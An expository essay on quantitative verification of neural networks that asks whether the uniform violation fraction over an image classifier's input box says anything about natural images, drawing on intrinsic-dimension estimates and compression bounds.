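# Data manifolds and whether the uniform volume of an input box measures a network's behaviour on anything but noise

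## The violation fraction and the data manifold

Quantitative verification measures the fraction of a neural network's input range, by volume, that leads to outputs breaking a stated rule. Ordinary verification determines only whether any input in the range breaks the rule. Much of the work on quantitative verification concerns controllers with a handful of inputs, such as collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The fraction is problematic for image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, because it gives every possible grid of pixel values the same weight, and nearly all such grids look like television static.

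### What a verifier checks

A neural network is a function *f* that turns a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the ambient dimension, into a list of outputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every value can run from 0 to 1, the possible images form a cube in 3,072 dimensions. This cube is the whole box, written $[0,1]^d$.

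A property pairs a set of inputs with a requirement on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an example from ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. The network receives five measurements of an encounter between two aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property forbids "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

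For images, the usual property is local robustness. If each pixel value of a correctly classified photograph $x_0$ can move up or down by at most ε, the possible images form a local box around $x_0$. The property requires the network to assign the same class to every image in this box. Testing cannot establish this. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts a test, which covers one input at a time, with a verifier, which must prove the requirement for every input in the region. The verifier searches for a counterexample and returns SAT if it finds one or UNSAT if it proves that none exists.

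UNSAT settles the matter. SAT leaves a good deal open, since one isolated bad point and a box that is half bad produce the same answer. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a count. They call the result the violation rate. For a box *B* and a property *P*, the violation fraction is

$$\text{violation fraction}(B)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in B : f(x)\ \text{violates}\ P\}}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

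The same formula applies to the whole box and to a local box, but they suit different properties. In a local box, the correct class is that of the photograph at the centre. Most of the whole box is static, for which nobody can name a correct class, so a property of the whole box must not depend on one. For example, it could require that a compressed copy of the network agree with the original.

Marzari and colleagues offer the fraction as an estimate of the probability that the network acts unsafely. They explain it by uniform sampling, where a fraction near 0.88 means that about eight or nine out of ten randomly drawn inputs will violate the property. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes the same ratio as an exact measure of the probability of meeting an adversarial perturbation. Both readings are right if inputs are drawn uniformly from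 the box. For real inputs that is an extra assumption, and it causes most of the trouble with images.

### Counting by recursive splitting

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues runs an ordinary verifier twice on the same box, once to look for an input that violates the property and once for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the box adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, the entire box counts as violating. If both kinds exist, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. It ends when every box is entirely satisfying or entirely violating, and the sizes of the violating boxes add up to the answer.

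Their worked example is a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that should never output a negative number. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. The algorithm finds 8,951 violations, a violation fraction of 87.7%.

The method is exact and very slow. Deciding whether a violation exists is already NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, their exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. (Earlier counting tools such as NPAQ avoided continuous networks altogether and worked on binarised ones.)

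They get round this with a randomised algorithm, CountingProVe. It samples some violating inputs, splits the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After enough splits the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, which the algorithm then scales back up. A single run can overshoot the true fraction, so the scaling includes a safety factor $2^{-\beta}$, which keeps the chance of an overestimate below $2^{-\beta}$. The lowest of *t* runs then overshoots with probability below $2^{-\beta t}$. With β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, that is less than 1%. Running the same procedure on the satisfying inputs gives an upper bound.

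After four hours, CountingProVe bounded the violation fraction for one of the ACAS Xu networks between 2.35% and 5.22%. The property concerns a distant and much slower intruder. A standard verifier would have returned one counterexample and stopped.

### Lower bounds from preimages

A second line of work starts from a set of outputs and considers its preimage, the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The preimage of the permitted outputs is the part of the box where the network behaves correctly. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) defines a quantitative property as a triple (*I*, *O*, *p*), which holds if at least a proportion *p* of the volume of the input set *I* leads to outputs in *O*. This means the violation fraction must be at most 1 − *p*.

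Their algorithm fills the good region from the inside with polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat faces. The networks consist of linear steps and ReLU units, which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. If *z* keeps the same sign across the box, the unit is linear there. Otherwise the algorithm encloses it between two straight lines. Chaining these enclosures from the output back to the input yields a linear function that lies below the network's score everywhere in the box. Wherever this function is at least zero, the true score is too, so those inputs provably satisfy the requirement. The first polytope is usually much smaller than the true good region, so the algorithm splits the box, either along an input or by the sign of one ReLU unit's input, and bounds each piece more tightly. The pieces do not overlap, so the volumes of their polytopes can be added.

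The algorithm uses random sampling to guide the splitting, but it computes the exact volume of the polytopes before it accepts a property, because a sampled volume would not prove the lower bound. In a parking example, a network assigns each point of a square to one of four lots. Two polytopes were enough to prove that it labels at least 95.2% of the first lot correctly, so the violation fraction is at most 4.8%. For an aircraft scenario, six polytopes gave a proven lower bound of 90.8%.

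Those problems have two and four inputs. Computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, and Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in their survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, report that a leading exact method works well at around ten dimensions but may run out of memory soon after that. So the results on images use volumes estimated by sampling. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska ran their algorithm on a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST collection, 784 pixels per image) and measured what share of the good region the polytopes covered. In a local box with ε = 0.05 they covered all of it, up to sampling error. At 0.07 the algorithm needed 247 polytopes to cover 75%, and at 0.09 it reached only 16.5% with 733. Going from 0.05 to 0.07 stretches each of the box's 784 sides by a factor of 1.4, which multiplies the volume by more than $10^{114}$.

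### Where both methods stand

Exact counting is still impractical. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) treats the exact preimage as infeasible to compute in general, and instead builds an approximate enumeration into the training of networks that certify the safety of a control system. Progress has come from accepting inexact results or using a smaller input box.

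*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sound guarantee with a probabilistic one. Its method, RF-ProVe, fits many shallow decision trees to random inputs, extracts the boxes that appear to contain only good inputs, and tests each box with fresh samples. If $n = \ln\delta/\ln R$ fresh samples all pass, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction *R* of the box is good. For 99.9% confidence and *R* = 0.995 this takes about 1,380 samples, whatever the number of input dimensions. Finding the boxes is harder, because the theoretical guarantee that they jointly cover most of the good region needs a training sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. On a simulated formation-flying task, RF-ProVe still reached 90% coverage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while the sound preimage method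 stopped at 79% after eleven minutes and a thousand polytopes.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the preimage method to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. The paper's program, PREMAP2, reached its target coverage within ten minutes on 70% of traffic-sign cases, compared with 36% for its predecessor. In these cases only a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels varies, so at most 108 of the image's 3,072 numbers can change.

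Real graffiti and sunbeams on road signs motivated the study of patches. PREMAP2 samples uniformly by default, as related methods do, so a patch of random coloured dots counts as much towards the measured volume as a patch of graffiti. Björklund and colleagues observe that the good region is often close to 100% of the box, because most perturbations not designed as attacks leave the predicted class unchanged. A harmful sticker can still exist when the fraction is this high. PREMAP2 also accepts non-uniform weights, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a safe output under a given input distribution.

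### The data manifold

The data distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs the network receives in use. For a camera above a motorway, it gives high probability to images of lorries at dusk and almost none to static. The data violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from this distribution violates the property. It differs from the violation fraction only in how it weights the inputs, but this alone can make one number near 0 and the other near 1.

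A toy world shows why the two weightings can differ so much. Suppose every image shows a red disc on a white wall. Three numbers determine each image: the disc's horizontal position, its vertical position and its radius. A function that turns these numbers into an image is called a generator. As the numbers vary, the images trace out a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 3,072-dimensional box. This surface is the toy world's data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension *m*, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, is 3.

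Shifting the disc slightly to the right in one such picture changes many pixels along its edge in a coordinated way and gives another possible picture. This change follows a tangent direction, and there are three independent ones. Darkening a single pixel of the bare wall gives a picture that no disc produces. This change follows a normal direction, at right angles to the surface, and there are 3,069 independent ones. Images on the surface are on-manifold, and all others are off-manifold. Unnatural inputs, such as pixel noise, lie far from the surface, and the camera would almost never produce them.

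Nobody can write down the generator for photographs of the real world, but the manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a set whose intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient dimension. Published estimates of that intrinsic dimension for common image collections range from about ten to a few dozen.

Adversarial examples complicate this account. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the network errs although the correct answer has not changed. For example, a network might label a stop sign as a speed limit when the image has a faint grain over it, though it is still obviously a stop sign. Such an image may lie off the manifold yet extremely close to it. Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. If a network in the disc world has to tell large discs from small ones and changes its answer when the disc moves two pixels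 to the left, the error is on-manifold because the moved disc is an ordinary picture.

### The objection

Doubts about images appear inside the counting literature too. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues left image collections out of their experiments, calling them "less meaningful for safety analysis" than control tasks, whose input regions a person can interpret and act on. The objection from the data manifold goes further and consists of three claims:

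- Natural images are thin in the box. They fill so little of its volume that a uniform draw would practically never produce one.
- The uniform volume therefore counts noise, and the violation fraction describes the network's behaviour on static.
- Behaviour on noise does not matter, because no camera will deliver such inputs.

The violation fraction of an image classifier is useless to someone who accepts all three claims, but any one of them can be false while the other two are true. Thinness has to be measured, and it depends on the inputs. The five numbers that describe an aircraft encounter, for example, can vary fairly freely, so a good part of their box may consist of encounters that could happen.

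Even if natural images occupy very little of the input box, that does not by itself show that the violation fraction over the box is irrelevant to a network's behaviour on them. The same weights produce the outputs on static and on photographs, so errors on one might correlate with errors on the other. Off-manifold points also need not look like noise. When ε is small, every point in a local box around an image of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign, although nearly all of those points are off-manifold.

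Whether behaviour on noise matters depends on how people use the network, so no measurement of volume can settle it. The claim that it does not matter is plausible for a sealed camera on a factory line, but much less plausible where an outsider can choose the input, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the data distribution.

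## How low-dimensional natural images are

The claim that natural images fill very little of the input box usually rests on the manifold hypothesis. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for it. Natural images are rare among uniform draws. A natural image can change slightly and remain natural, which suggests that natural images form a smooth surface rather than scattered points. Generators produce convincing images from short lists of latent numbers, and compression can remove much of a photograph's data without a noticeable change. Learning also suggests a low dimension, because the number of examples a learner needs generally grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. If photographs varied in thousands of independent directions, no realistic collection would be large enough to learn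 from.

A set can occupy a tiny fraction of the box's volume and still have full dimension. For example, a smaller cube inside the box with sides a tenth as long extends in all 3,072 directions, yet a uniform draw from the box lands in it with probability $10^{-3072}$. Rarity under uniform sampling therefore does not establish low dimension, and researchers have to estimate the dimension from actual images.

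### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Most estimators of dimension measure how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If dots cover a sheet of paper evenly, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of dots inside it. If they fill a room evenly, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. On an *m*-dimensional surface the number grows as $r^m$, whatever the ambient dimension, so we can estimate *m* from the growth rate without knowing the surface's shape.

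The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) applies this idea to the smallest possible neighbourhood. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes it alongside seven other methods. TwoNN treats each image in a collection as a point in the box and finds the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other image and $r_2$ to the second nearest. It then computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, which is always at least 1.

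Suppose the surface is flat and the data evenly dense out to the distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in an *m*-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds a number *c* exactly when the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius $r_2/c$, which takes up a share $c^{-m}$ of the larger one. Hence

$$P(\mu \le c) = 1 - c^{-m}, \qquad c \ge 1.$$

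The density of the data has dropped out, so it does no harm that some kinds of picture are more common than others, as long as the density is nearly constant between close neighbours. Writing *F*(*c*) for the probability on the left and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\bigl(1-F(c)\bigr) = m \log c.$$

The method sorts the ratios from the whole collection, estimates *F* at each value as the share of ratios at or below it, and plots the left side against log *c*. The points should lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the estimate of *m*.

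The formula also shows why high dimensions are hard to measure. Half of all ratios should lie below $2^{1/m}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.26 in three dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.017 in forty. Telling twenty dimensions from forty means detecting a difference of less than two per cent in a typical ratio, so slight unevenness in the data can change the estimate greatly.

The older maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses *k* neighbours instead of two. If $r_j$ is the distance from an image to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the version now in common use is

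$$\frac{1}{\hat m} = \text{average of } \log\frac{r_k}{r_j} \text{ over all images and all } j<k.$$

A larger *k* makes the estimate steadier, but the assumptions of flatness and even density must then hold over a wider neighbourhood. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, treat TwoNN as the special case *k* = 2. The two methods therefore share most of their weaknesses.

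### Figures for common image collections

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to seven image collections. For ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 numbers each, they found an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, depending on *k*. For CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they found 13 to 26. On the smaller collections, they also ran TwoNN, GeoMLE and an estimator based on distances along a graph of neighbours. GeoMLE tries to correct the maximum-likelihood estimate for curvature and uneven density.

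| Collection | Numbers per image | Max. likelihood, *k* = 3 to 20 | TwoNN | Graph distance | GeoMLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 9 | 8 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 11 | 7 | 96 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | – | – | – |

Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension range from 7 to 96. The TwoNN estimator gives handwritten digits a higher dimension than the photographs of CIFAR-100, which is hard to believe. But even 96 is about 3% of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's pixel space.

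Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because it did best on images whose dimension they could control. They used BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 latent numbers into a picture, and held most of those numbers at zero while varying the rest. The number of free latents is an upper limit on the images' intrinsic dimension. With ten free latents and pictures of basenji dogs, the maximum-likelihood estimates settled around 10 as the sample grew. TwoNN and GeoMLE greatly overestimated the dimension, and the graph method greatly underestimated it.

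Later researchers largely made the same choice. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), which compares natural and medical images, uses maximum likelihood by default and keeps *k* = 20. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that studies of image collections unanimously find dimensions orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the studies rely on the same ratios of neighbour distances.

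### Why the estimates run low

For the same basenji pictures, the estimates level off at about 32 dimensions. From 10,000 images with *k* = 20, Pope and colleagues got 11.8 for 8 free latents, 19.0 for 16, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The generator may produce only about thirty dimensions of variation, since the number of latents is just an upper limit, or the estimator may be unable to produce much higher values from 10,000 images.

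A second experiment removes that ambiguity. Pope and colleagues added uniform random noise to CIFAR-10 in a chosen number of directions, so the true dimension was at least that number. With 256 noise directions and *k* = 5, the estimate was 27.6, compared with 21 for the clean images. With 2,560 directions, it was 196.6, less than a tenth of the true dimension. An estimate in the twenties can therefore occur when the true dimension is at least 256.

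Much of this comes from having too few samples. In *m* dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^m$ times as many points. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, it would take about 67 million times as many images. Without them, neighbouring images show quite different things, and the surface may not be flat, or the density even, over such distances. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found the same weakness with 1,000 points spread evenly over spheres of 2 to 20 dimensions. Five of the eight estimators they tested, including TwoNN and maximum likelihood, underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. Methods that fit a flat patch to each neighbourhood and count its directions did better on the spheres but worse on a surface with irregular curvature.

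Noise causes the opposite error, overestimation. A camera sensor adds a small, nearly independent error to every pixel, so at the finest scale a collection of photographs extends in all *d* directions. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added Gaussian noise to points on a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space, all eight methods gave higher estimates. TwoNN was among the most sensitive, as one would expect of a method that uses only the shortest distances. More data does not help, because it brings neighbours closer together, and noise then makes up more of the distance between them. They also cite a theorem by Kim and colleagues that the risk of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially as the sample grows, but it applies to points lying exactly on a manifold with limited curvature. In current image collections, even the nearest pictures usually differ by far more than sensor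 noise, so underestimation is probably the larger error.

Researchers often treat estimates of intrinsic dimension as lower bounds and compare only their order. Schulte and Rügamer give a reason to distrust even the order. The layers of nearly all neural networks are Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances only by a limited factor and so cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through them. Yet the estimated dimension typically rises through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise for single classes of ImageNet. The estimator's bias must therefore differ from one set of points to another, even when a network has computed the second set from the first.

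Some independent evidence supports the order in which these estimates rank image collections. Pope and colleagues applied up to four kinds of transformation, such as shifting and rotating, to a set of letter images. The estimated dimension rose with each added kind, from 3.2 with none to 9.4 with all four. They also trained classifiers on BigGAN pictures and found that the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same accuracy when more latents were free to vary, while enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had almost no effect. Real collections followed roughly the same pattern. ImageNet very probably varies in more ways than handwritten digits, but the estimate of 43 is weak evidence of how many.

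### A separate manifold for each class

Using a single estimate for ImageNet also assumes that all its images have the same number of dimensions. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is implausible even for handwritten digits, because an 8 should take more numbers to describe than a 1. It proposes that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions, and that class labels roughly correspond to these manifolds.

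Brown and colleagues tested whether the pieces are disconnected by comparing image generators. A continuous generator whose latent numbers come from one connected range can produce only a connected set of images, so if it produces 2s and 8s, it must also produce shapes in between. If the real data have gaps, a separate generator for each class should therefore do better than one generator for everything. The researchers gave both arrangements the same amount of computation and compared them by FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). Splitting by class improved FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random worsened it to 23.7 and 154.7, so the extra parameters of several generators do not explain the gain.

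The results on the other datasets are less clear. On SVHN the random split scored better than the split by class (77.6 against 83.7, where lower is better), though with a large margin of error. On CIFAR-100 the split by class did much worse than a single generator, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. Generating only horses is also easier than generating ten kinds of thing, which would help a single-class generator even if the classes were connected.

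The evidence for varying dimension is more direct. Brown and colleagues ran the maximum-likelihood estimator on each class separately. In every dataset except SVHN, the estimates differed widely between classes, and the pattern was mostly stable across values of *k*. They repeated the estimates on subsamples to check that the differences were not due to chance. The estimator's faults still apply, but a shortage of samples cannot easily explain different estimates for two classes of similar size in the same dataset.

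### Measuring density instead

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the probability density at any point of the box, without assuming that images lie on a surface. They used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels, so *d* is 4,096.

Guth and colleagues build on diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise. An ideal denoiser moves a noisy image in the direction in which the density rises most steeply, so denoising shows how density changes from one image to the next. It does not by itself give reliable density values for images that lie far apart, so they also trained the network to predict how the density changes with the amount of noise. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, with a known density, and they can work back from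 there to a density for clean images.

Two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave almost the same density to each image once each had 100,000 examples, so the density depends little on which photographs a network was trained on. Both networks could still be wrong in the same way, and Guth and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. On held-out images, their model's average score was comparable to those of leading density models. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to correlated noise and used it to restore damaged images, with results competitive with established methods. Guth and Simoncelli are co-authors of that paper, so it is not an independent check.

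The densities of the 50,000 test images span a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. The densest regions contain pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least dense contain pictures full of fine texture. Textured pictures still appear in the collection because there are vastly more possible ones, which nearly cancels out their low density.

Guth and colleagues then measured dimension around individual images. They add Gaussian noise of variance *t* to every pixel of an image *x*, which gives a noisy image *y*, and let the best possible denoiser reconstruct *x*. If natural images near *x* form a flat surface, the denoiser can remove the noise in the normal directions but not in the tangent directions, where the noisy result is itself a natural image. Each tangent direction therefore leaves an average squared error of *t*, and dividing the total error by *t* counts the directions:

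$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)=\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert x-\hat x(y)\rVert^2\bigr],$$

where $\hat x(y)$ is the denoiser's reconstruction. If all images lay on one smooth *m*-dimensional manifold, this number would be close to *m* for every image at small noise levels.

Instead, they found images with almost every effective dimension up to the full 4,096 occurring together at noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$. At the upper end, the noise is clearly visible as grain, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness scale. The surroundings of high-density images were low-dimensional even at small noise levels, while those of low-density images were nearly full-dimensional even at fairly large ones.

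These figures need some care at the smallest scales. The model gives every point of the box some density, so its effective dimension must reach 4,096 at small enough scales, whatever photographs are like. Pixel values are also rounded to 256 levels, which obscures anything below a variance of about $10^{-5}$. Neither problem affects the differences between images at larger variances, which are the real evidence against a single low dimension.

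These results may be consistent with the figures of Pope and colleagues, because they measure variation at different scales. Pope and colleagues' figures come from distances between neighbouring photographs in a collection, whereas the denoiser measures variation around a single photograph at the scale of faint noise. Effective dimension falls towards zero as the noise grows, so a method that works at a coarser scale should find a lower dimension.

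The learned density conflicts more sharply with Brown and colleagues, because fading an image towards uniform grey makes it more probable. Any two images are therefore joined by a path of high-density images that fades out the first and fades in the second. Whether the classes are disconnected then depends on whether a washed-out photograph of a horse counts as natural. A camera in fog would produce such photographs, but a labelled collection would contain few of them.

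### Thin set or uneven density

The claim that natural images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold is the hardest version of the hypothesis to defend, because sensor noise alone moves photographs off the manifold. Researchers who rely on the hypothesis usually admit this. In *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) design an image generator around the assumption of low dimension, but call that assumption "an empirical and conjectural premise". They prove their results for data exactly on a manifold, and expect real images to behave the same way when the noise is much larger than the thickness of the layer around the manifold that contains them. Their generator passes each image patch through a narrow bottleneck and still produces competitive images, which suggests that patches have low-dimensional structure at the scale that matters to viewers.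 Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list weaker versions of the hypothesis, in which the dimension varies, the surface has sharp points, or most of the probability lies only near the surface.

Natural images may lie near a thin set whose dimension differs from place to place, or they may have only a density that varies enormously across the box, with no definite edge. Guth and colleagues' results favour the second description for heavily textured pictures. The dimensions they measured are also too high to explain how networks learn from so few photographs, which weakens the argument from learning. They conclude that image densities must have some further regularity.

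The objection's first claim, that natural images are thin in the box, holds under either description. The choice of description matters more for local boxes. Uniform changes of up to 0.05 per pixel have a variance of about 0.0008, well within the range where effective dimension differed so much between images. For a small object on a white background, nearly every point of such a box is off-manifold, because real white backgrounds do not have that grain. For a close-up of gravel, many of the same changes may give another plausible picture of gravel, and the uniform measure on the local box would then cover images that a camera could take.

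## What share of the input box natural images occupy

A surface with fewer dimensions than the input box has no volume in it, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Natural images would therefore occupy none of the box's volume if they lay exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues usually assume in their survey. Real photographs lie at best near such a manifold, so a realistic estimate of their share has to give the manifold some thickness.

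### A thickened surface

Suppose that 20 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take any value from 0 to 1, while each of the other 3,052 must stay within 0.1 of some fixed value. Each restricted number then has an interval of length 0.2 to move in, so the share of the box is

$$0.2^{3052}\approx 10^{-2133}.$$

The tolerance of 0.1 is generous, since it is about 25 of the 256 brightness levels and would look like heavy grain. The slab can also bend into a curved sheet if the "fixed" values depend on the 20 free numbers. Its volume stays the same because those values still have as much room as before.

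Uncertainty about the intrinsic dimension of images hardly affects this result. With 96 free numbers, the highest estimate for CIFAR-10, the share is $10^{-2080}$. With half of all the numbers free, it is still only $10^{-1074}$. Widening the tolerance has a larger effect, but even if the 3,052 numbers can vary by 0.45 in either direction, the share is $10^{-140}$.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that natural images lie near a single sheet. A thickened surface could fill much of the box if it folded back over itself often enough, which would take about $10^{2133}$ separate layers. That seems very unlikely, but estimates of dimension cannot exclude it because they describe only small neighbourhoods.

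### Counting compressed images

Compression gives a bound without assuming that images lie on a surface. A lossless code gives each image its own string of bits, from which a decoder can recover the image exactly. There are $2^{L+1}-1$ strings of at most *L* bits, so fewer than $2^{L+1}$ images can have codes that short.

An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 8 bits for each of its 3,072 numbers, or 24,576 bits in total, so there are $2^{24576}$ possible images. If an image compresses to 5 bits per dimension, its code has 15,360 bits. The images that compress this well therefore make up less than

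$$\frac{2^{15361}}{2^{24576}}=2^{-9215}\approx 10^{-2774}$$

of all possible images. The same figure applies to volume. Dividing every side of the box into 256 equal intervals cuts the box into small cubes of equal size, one for each 8-bit image.

This holds for every lossless code. A code can give photographs short strings only by giving other images long ones. The decoder may contain a large neural network, as long as its designers fix the network in advance and anything tailored to a particular image counts towards the length of that image's code. *FMT* (Ali, 2026) describes a recent format that adjusts its network to each photograph and stores the adjustment in the file, where it takes up between 0.14% and 1.2% of the space.

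### Measured code lengths

Common image formats compress CIFAR-10 to close to 5 bits per dimension, and better ones use fewer. *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression* (2019) reports averages of 5.89 bits for PNG, 5.20 for JPEG 2000 and 4.37 for FLIF, which builds decision trees to predict pixels. The paper's own neural method reached 3.34.

Newer methods start from a model that assigns a probability to every possible image. A value with probability *p* takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, as Ali explains, so a model that gives real photographs higher probabilities also gives them shorter codes. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes this negative log-likelihood as a lower bound on the bits needed. Researchers usually report it instead of a measured file size.

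*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) compares CIFAR-10 results. The lowest is 2.35 bits per dimension, for W-PCDM, a diffusion model from *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025). As a working compressor, W-PCDM needed 2.37 bits per dimension on average.

That compressor encodes the images in a chain, and compressing a single image with it takes extra bits. The count of bit strings therefore does not apply directly to single images, but the probabilities give the same bound without a compressor. If more than $2^L$ images each had a probability of at least $2^{-L}$, their probabilities would add up to more than 1, so at most $2^L$ images can be that probable.

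Many models assign a density to each point of the box, not a probability to each 8-bit image. *StAD* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which takes the negative logarithm of the density per dimension and adds an offset for the pixel scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and 256 levels, the offset is 8:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=8-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}.$$

A uniform density has *p* = 1 everywhere and so requires the full 8 bits. Because real images use only 256 levels, a model could appear to do extremely well by placing an arbitrarily high spike of density on each level. Shen and colleagues describe the standard remedy, dequantization, which adds random noise to the pixel values so that each image spreads over its small cube.

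Using their learned density, Guth and colleagues directly estimated that natural images occupy about $10^{-1.14d}$ of the box, or roughly $10^{-4670}$, for grey ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. This corresponds to 4.20 bits per dimension, or about $10^{5180}$ natural images out of $10^{9860}$ possible images.

### From an average to a share of images

All these figures are averages, which can hide large differences between images. Suppose half of all photographs need 1 bit per dimension and the other half need 7. The average is 4, but a set containing both halves may have to be $2^{3d}$ times larger than the average implies. The count of $10^{5180}$ images would be a fair estimate if nearly all photographs were about equally probable, but the densities that Guth and colleagues measured vary enormously.

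Markov's inequality avoids this problem. If a quantity is never negative and its average is *a*, at most a share *a*/*c* of cases can reach *c* or more. Code lengths are never negative, so at least a share 1 − *a*/*c* of the images need fewer than *c* bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 averages give the following minimum shares.

| Method | Average bits per dimension | Images below 5 bits (at most $10^{-2774}$ of the box) | Images below 7 bits (at most $10^{-924}$ of the box) |
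| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNG | 5.89 | no guarantee | 16% |
| JPEG 2000 | 5.20 | no guarantee | 26% |
| FLIF | 4.37 | 13% | 38% |
| Integer discrete flow | 3.34 | 33% | 52% |
| W-PCDM (likelihood) | 2.35 | 53% | 66% |

The images need 2.35 bits per dimension on average, so at least half need fewer than 4.7. Half of CIFAR-10 therefore lies in a set that fills less than $10^{-3051}$ of the box. By the same reasoning, 70% of the images lie in less than $10^{-154}$ of it. This reasoning cannot cover a much larger share, because at 70.6% the threshold reaches 8 bits per dimension, the size of an uncompressed image.

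Markov's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for some images having a code length of zero and the rest having very long codes. The log-densities that Guth and colleagues measured are distributed differently, with a long tail of very probable images and a much shorter tail of improbable ones. The images with long codes are the heavily textured ones, a pattern that Zilberstein and colleagues also found when their model filled in missing parts of pictures. The inequality would be unnecessary if researchers published the code length of every test image instead of the average.

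The averages are also inexact. Guth and colleagues warn that differences in image preparation, in the conversion from density to probability and in the type of estimate can each shift the result by half a bit per dimension or more. Shen and colleagues report about 2.50 bits per dimension for their model on CIFAR-10 with a new bound, but 2.69 with the standard one. Even if W-PCDM's average were 2.85 instead of 2.35, half of the images would still lie in less than $10^{-2127}$ of the box.

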